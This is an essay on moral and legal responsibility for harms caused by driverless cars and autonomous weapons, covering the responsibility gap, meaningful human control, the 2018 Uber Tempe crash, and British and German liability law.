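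The same accident can look foreseeable or unforeseeable depending on how we describe it. Suppose a driverless car hits a parked van covered in a new kind of paint that absorbs the lidar's laser light. The developers could not have known about this paint, but every lidar engineer knows that some surfaces return too little light to detect. A description as broad as "the software failed" would make every accident foreseeable, since everyone knows that software sometimes fails.

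A sensible test of responsibility is whether the developers could have worked out what to do from knowing about the risk. Knowing that some surfaces absorb laser light is a reason to add radar or check the cameras. The general knowledge that software can fail doesn't point to a specific repair, but it is a reason to start with a small fleet and low speeds.

A harm also becomes foreseeable once it has happened. A hospital that stored its ampoules the same way after *Roe* would have been negligent. An operator with 3,000 identical cars therefore can't plead ignorance about a fault that appeared in one of them last month.

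### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that autonomous machines will cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias made this argument about learning machines in general in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
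2. Autonomous machines sometimes do things that neither their developers nor their users could foresee or control.
3. No person is therefore responsible for those things.
4. The machine isn't responsible either, because punishing or blaming it would make no sense.
5. Nobody is responsible.

Sparrow adds that killing in war is permissible only if somebody can be held responsible for it. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

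The claim that machines can't be responsible is the least disputed, at least for now. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that blaming something is pointless if blame can't affect it. The chapter doesn't rule out that a machine might one day feel pain, but notes that this would not be enough to make it responsible, since dogs feel pain and we don't hold them morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

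The chapter also distinguishes the responsibility gap, where a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame, from the "problem of many hands", where many people deserve some blame but it is hard to say how much each deserves. The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge in 1987, which killed nearly 200 people, was a case of many hands. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not given the captain a warning light.

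### Releasing a machine despite known ignorance

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, argues against the claim that people are responsible only for what they could foresee in detail. Those who deploy an autonomous weapon can't know exactly what it will do at a given moment, but they know it is likely to behave in ways they haven't foreseen, and they choose to impose that risk on the people around it.

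Suppose a commander knows that a weapon attacks the wrong target in one of every 200 attacks on average, but can't predict which ones. If she orders 100 attacks, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. She can't say afterwards that a mistake was unforeseeable, because she could have calculated its probability before the launch. As with the boy's burns, the kind of harm was foreseeable.

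A person can be responsible for a risk without being to blame for it. A doctor who has good reason to prescribe a drug with a rare fatal side effect owes the family an explanation if the patient dies, but she has done nothing wrong. Leveringhaus likewise distinguishes reasonable risks from reckless ones. His argument closes much of the gap in responsibility but leaves the harder question of which risks are reasonable.

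He also questions Sparrow's premise about war. In one tradition of moral philosophy, whether a killing is permissible depends on the attacker's intentions. In another, it depends on whether the target is liable to attack, for example because he is responsible for an unjust threat. On the second view, attacking such a target could be permissible even if no one could be held responsible for the attack. This helps to defend attacks on people who are liable, but not attacks that hit civilians by mistake.

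Leveringhaus concludes that autonomous weapons are problematic for now because they are unpredictable. An autonomous submarine might mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel, and a robot that learns during an occupation might start treating all children as threats after one throws a rock at it. He doesn't find autonomous weapons uniquely repugnant, since artillery also kills whichever soldier is in the wrong place. But he considers it reckless to release them in most places where armies have recently fought, though perhaps not in very remote ones.

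He anticipates the objection that soldiers are unpredictable too, and answers that the weapons won't replace soldiers like for like, so human errors will continue alongside the machines' errors. He also doubts that current machines perform better than people, and points out that an armed system can do far more damage than one soldier. Better machines could change the performance comparison, and limits on a weapon's use can reduce the damage. His conclusion is therefore strongest for a weapon that roams a town for hours, and much weaker for a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea.

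### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that people can control a machine without watching it or steering each action as it happens, if the machine meets two conditions.

The tracking condition requires the machine to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. If children are at the target, the system should detect them and change its behaviour, and if there are none, it should not report any. Getting the right answer in tests isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies well until researchers realised it was relying on snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that recognised tanks by the mud around them would fail the condition in the same way.

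The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the machine understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a gap can occur. For example, programmers might know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander might accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, because the army trained her badly. Nobody then has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that the tracing condition requires.

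This example seems closer to negligence than to a true gap. Somebody decided how much training the commander would get, and the programmers could have asked who would read their list of limitations. A reasonable effort by either would have ensured that the person responsible also knew the weapon's limitations. The tracing condition is therefore more useful for checking before deployment whether such a person exists than for assigning blame afterwards. To apply it, a reviewer can ask the person who will sign the launch order to describe three situations in which the weapon fails.

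The two conditions also don't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knows that a weapon can't tell civilians from combatants, and uses it on a town for that reason, has it fully under control but is guilty of a crime.

### The moral gambit

Another reply is that people can be responsible for outcomes they didn't foresee. Under a proposal known as the moral gambit, the people who design, develop and deploy an autonomous weapon accept responsibility in advance for whatever it does, including what they can't predict. They hope nothing goes wrong and agree to take the blame if something does.

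Whoever accepts this responsibility has to do so voluntarily and be well informed. An army can't attach it to a rank, since that would make officers scapegoats for events they didn't understand. The army also has to support those who accept by buying systems people can interpret, keeping records of how engineers built them, and setting up ways to compensate victims. The proposal's supporters would allow the gambit only for weapons meant not to kill, such as those that disable equipment. They argue that with a lethal weapon, the officer would be gambling with other people's lives.

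The proposal has the advantage that victims know whom to ask for an explanation. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy, just as a mother doesn't become guilty of her son's crime by confessing to it. If the officer is to blame, it must be because she released the weapon knowing that she couldn't predict what it would do. Another officer who did the same without agreeing to take the blame would then be just as blameworthy. The agreement matters mainly because nobody may release the weapon until somebody has agreed to answer for it.

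The line between lethal and non-lethal weapons is also less clear than it looks, because it depends on what the weapon is for. A drone that attacks an unattended radar might kill a technician who has come to repair it. The officer who launched the drone has risked the technician's life, even though she didn't mean to.

### When acting on a machine's belief is justified

If releasing an unpredictable machine can be either reasonable or reckless, people need a way to tell which it is. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) looks for one in theories of knowledge.

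Devitt describes a case in which a true belief with a good justification isn't knowledge, contrary to the traditional view. A tank crew's data feed, which has always been reliable, shows civilians in front of a building, so the crew holds fire. An enemy has hacked the feed and is sending false images, but civilians happen to be there anyway. The crew's belief is true and seems well justified, but it is right only by luck, because the crew would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty.

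Devitt considers three theories that could guide designers:

- In reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. This suits software whose reasoning nobody can follow, because testers can measure how often it is right.
- In virtue epistemology, a belief has to be true because of the believer's skill. An archer who hits the target only because a gust of wind corrected her shot has succeeded, but not through skill.
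- In Bayesian epistemology, beliefs come in degrees, and the believer revises them as evidence arrives.

She proposes combining the last two. A drone could navigate on rational belief, acting on the best available probabilities, but it would need knowledge before using lethal force, with several levels of checking and appropriate human control. If it lost contact with its operators and had only its own camera, it might have to abandon the attack.

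A simple calculation shows why the same confidence can justify one act and not another. Let p be the probability that the machine's belief is true, G the good that acting on it does if it is true, and H the harm if it is false. Acting is worthwhile on average if pG > (1 − p)H, which means

p > H / (G + H)

If braking for a real pedestrian does 1,000 times as much good as braking for nothing does harm, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If attacking a civilian vehicle is 99 times as bad as letting a military one escape, the weapon should fire only when the probability that the vehicle is military is above 99%. It should not fire at 95%, even though that probability is far higher than the car needs to brake.

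This only works if the machine is well calibrated, and a hacked feed or an unfamiliar town can prevent that. The threshold therefore also needs a check that relies on different data. Devitt's requirement of knowledge has a related weakness. A belief has to be true to count as knowledge, and nobody can confirm before firing that the target is what it seems. In practice, the requirement means getting better evidence and more independent checks, and somebody still has to decide how much is enough.

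**Opaque systems.** An opaque system is one whose users, and often developers, can't follow how it gets from input to output. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) leave more of the decision to the people in charge. They argue that the default should be not to use such a system unless it clearly improves on the alternatives, and that nobody should deploy one without at least a minimal understanding of how it works and what mistakes it makes.

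They treat good judgement as a limited resource. Suppose a commander can manage the present threats herself but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She might let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles so that she can concentrate on decisions about people. If she is too tired or inexperienced to set sensible limits for the system, her superior should take over the decision. In their view, handing a task to a machine can move responsibility from one person to another but never removes it.

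Wood and Rebera's advice fits the tracing condition well, since it keeps a person who understands the system in charge of it. However, they also suggest that someone who has delegated tasks should end the day with almost no capacity for judgement left, because otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. This seems unwise, because nobody can measure that capacity so precisely, and a commander who has used it up will be in trouble if the machine fails in the evening. It is safer to decide in advance, while rested, which tasks the machine may take over and when.

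### The prosecution after the Tempe crash

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe. The case is useful for testing these ideas because investigators established a good deal about who knew what. The car detected her more than five seconds before impact but did not predict that she would cross its path, while the operator was looking down.

The operator's job existed because the software made mistakes, so she could foresee that someone might die if she stopped watching the road. She could foresee this kind of harm without knowing why the software might fail.

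Prosecutors said she was streaming a television programme on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was looking at work messages on another phone. If her lawyers were right, she was still not watching the road, but her employer's messages had helped distract her.

Testing and supervision would have revealed the danger to Uber before the crash. The company could have discovered the main fault by having someone push a bicycle across a test track away from a crosswalk. Even that test was hardly necessary, because its operators routinely met people crossing that way. Uber also had reason to expect inattentive operators, because people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works. Yet a few months before the crash it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and it rarely checked the video recordings of its operators. Five days before the crash, a manager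 warned executives by email that the test cars were regularly having accidents.

The regulators knew little about the software, largely because of their own policies. Arizona had invited companies to test there and asked for very little safety information. The federal government had only a voluntary scheme for companies to publish assessments of their own safety. Neither could have known how the software classified a bicycle, but either could have asked what it did when someone crossed outside a crosswalk.

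The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, and Arizona's weak oversight, among the contributing factors. The criminal law treated Uber and the operator very differently. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of the victim's family. In 2020, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded not guilty, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

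In Arizona, criminal negligence means failing to notice a serious and unjustifiable risk, while endangerment requires recklessness, which means noticing the risk and ignoring it. By accepting the plea, the operator formally admitted to a worse state of mind than negligence, but not to causing the death.

This was a case of many hands rather than a responsibility gap, but only the operator was prosecuted. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the operator's position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The operator deserved some of the blame, but she controlled one car for one evening, while Uber could have made its whole fleet safer by fixing the software and putting a second person back in each car. If the law punishes only the last person who could have intervened, companies have a reason to keep such a person in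 the car whether or not they can do the job.

### Cars without a driver in British and German law

When a driverless car injures someone, there is no driver to prosecute. Britain and Germany both let the injured person claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the government for how the car drives. A car that travels without anyone in charge of it also needs a licensed operator. The government can fine these companies or suspend a car's authorisation, and withholding safety information from the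 government or falsifying it can be a crime. The government plans to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

German law places liability first on the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner or the company that runs it. The keeper is liable for injuries the car causes in operation, even if nobody did anything wrong, unless an extraordinary outside event caused the accident. For automated driving, the law limits this liability to €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries, and the keeper must carry insurance. A 2021 law on driverless cars also requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the driving system remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes.

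| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the injured person first | The car's insurer | The keeper, through compulsory insurance |
| Does the injured person have to prove carelessness? | No | No |
| Who answers for the driving | The authorised self-driving entity | The manufacturer and keeper, under separate duties |
| Named person on duty | Not required by the Act itself; the licensed operator must oversee the journey | The technical supervisor |

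Both systems handle unforeseeable harm better than the law of negligence does. If a driverless car hits a van because the van's paint is invisible to lidar, the injured person is compensated even if nobody knew about the problem. The manufacturer may not have to pay, because both countries' product liability laws excuse defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time. The insurer then bears the cost and spreads it across everyone who pays premiums.

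Compensation doesn't settle who was to blame, and insurance can weaken a company's incentive to find out. Britain's duty to disclose safety information is therefore an important part of its scheme, as an American case shows. After a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the company gave federal investigators a report that left out the dragging. Nobody could have foreseen that sequence of events, but Cruise knew about it when it wrote the report. In 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

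Victims of autonomous weapons have nothing comparable. States sometimes pay compensation, as the United States did after one of its soldiers murdered Afghan civilians in 2012, a case Leveringhaus cites to show that responsibility can rest with the state. But such payments are often voluntary, and civilians can rarely sue a foreign army. International criminal courts can punish commanders for crimes they should have known their soldiers were committing, but a machine can't commit a crime. For most war crimes, the International Criminal Court also requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who was merely reckless with an unpredictable weapon would probably escape conviction. If there is a responsibility gap, it is mainly legal, and states could close it by making reckless use of such weapons a crime.

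### What each party owes

The knowledge condition gives people an incentive not to look for faults, because they can then say they didn't know about them. The remedy is to give each party a duty to look for the faults it is best placed to discover.

| | Test | Disclose | Monitor | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Situations that an attentive person would handle easily, and each kind of poor visibility | Misses and false alarms in each condition, and what nobody has tested | Near misses and unexpected behaviour across all copies of the software | To release a version with a known dangerous fault |
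| Fleet operator or military | The machine in the area of use, with the people who will supervise it | Incidents, including those that hurt nobody | Whether supervisors are alert and have time to act | To use the machine outside the tested conditions |
| Regulator or weapons reviewer | A sample of the developer's claims, independently | The reasons for approval and its limits | The record after each major update | To approve a machine without evidence |
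| Supervisor or commander | Their own ability to step in, through drills | Fatigue, confusion and faults | The machine and the people near it | To start or continue if they can't intervene or foresee the effects well enough |

A person who can't refuse a task shouldn't be blamed when it goes wrong. If a company requires a safety driver to stay alert for a whole shift and would fire her for reporting that she can't, the company is responsible for what happens when she looks away. Likewise, if superiors order an officer to launch a weapon after she has told them she doesn't understand it, they are responsible for what happens.

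Some harm will remain that no reasonable test would have predicted. The company or state that benefits from the machine should pay for that harm, even though nobody is to blame, because the injured person never agreed to the risk. It should also investigate and share the results with others who use similar machines. If the same thing happens again, none of them will be able to claim it was unforeseeable.
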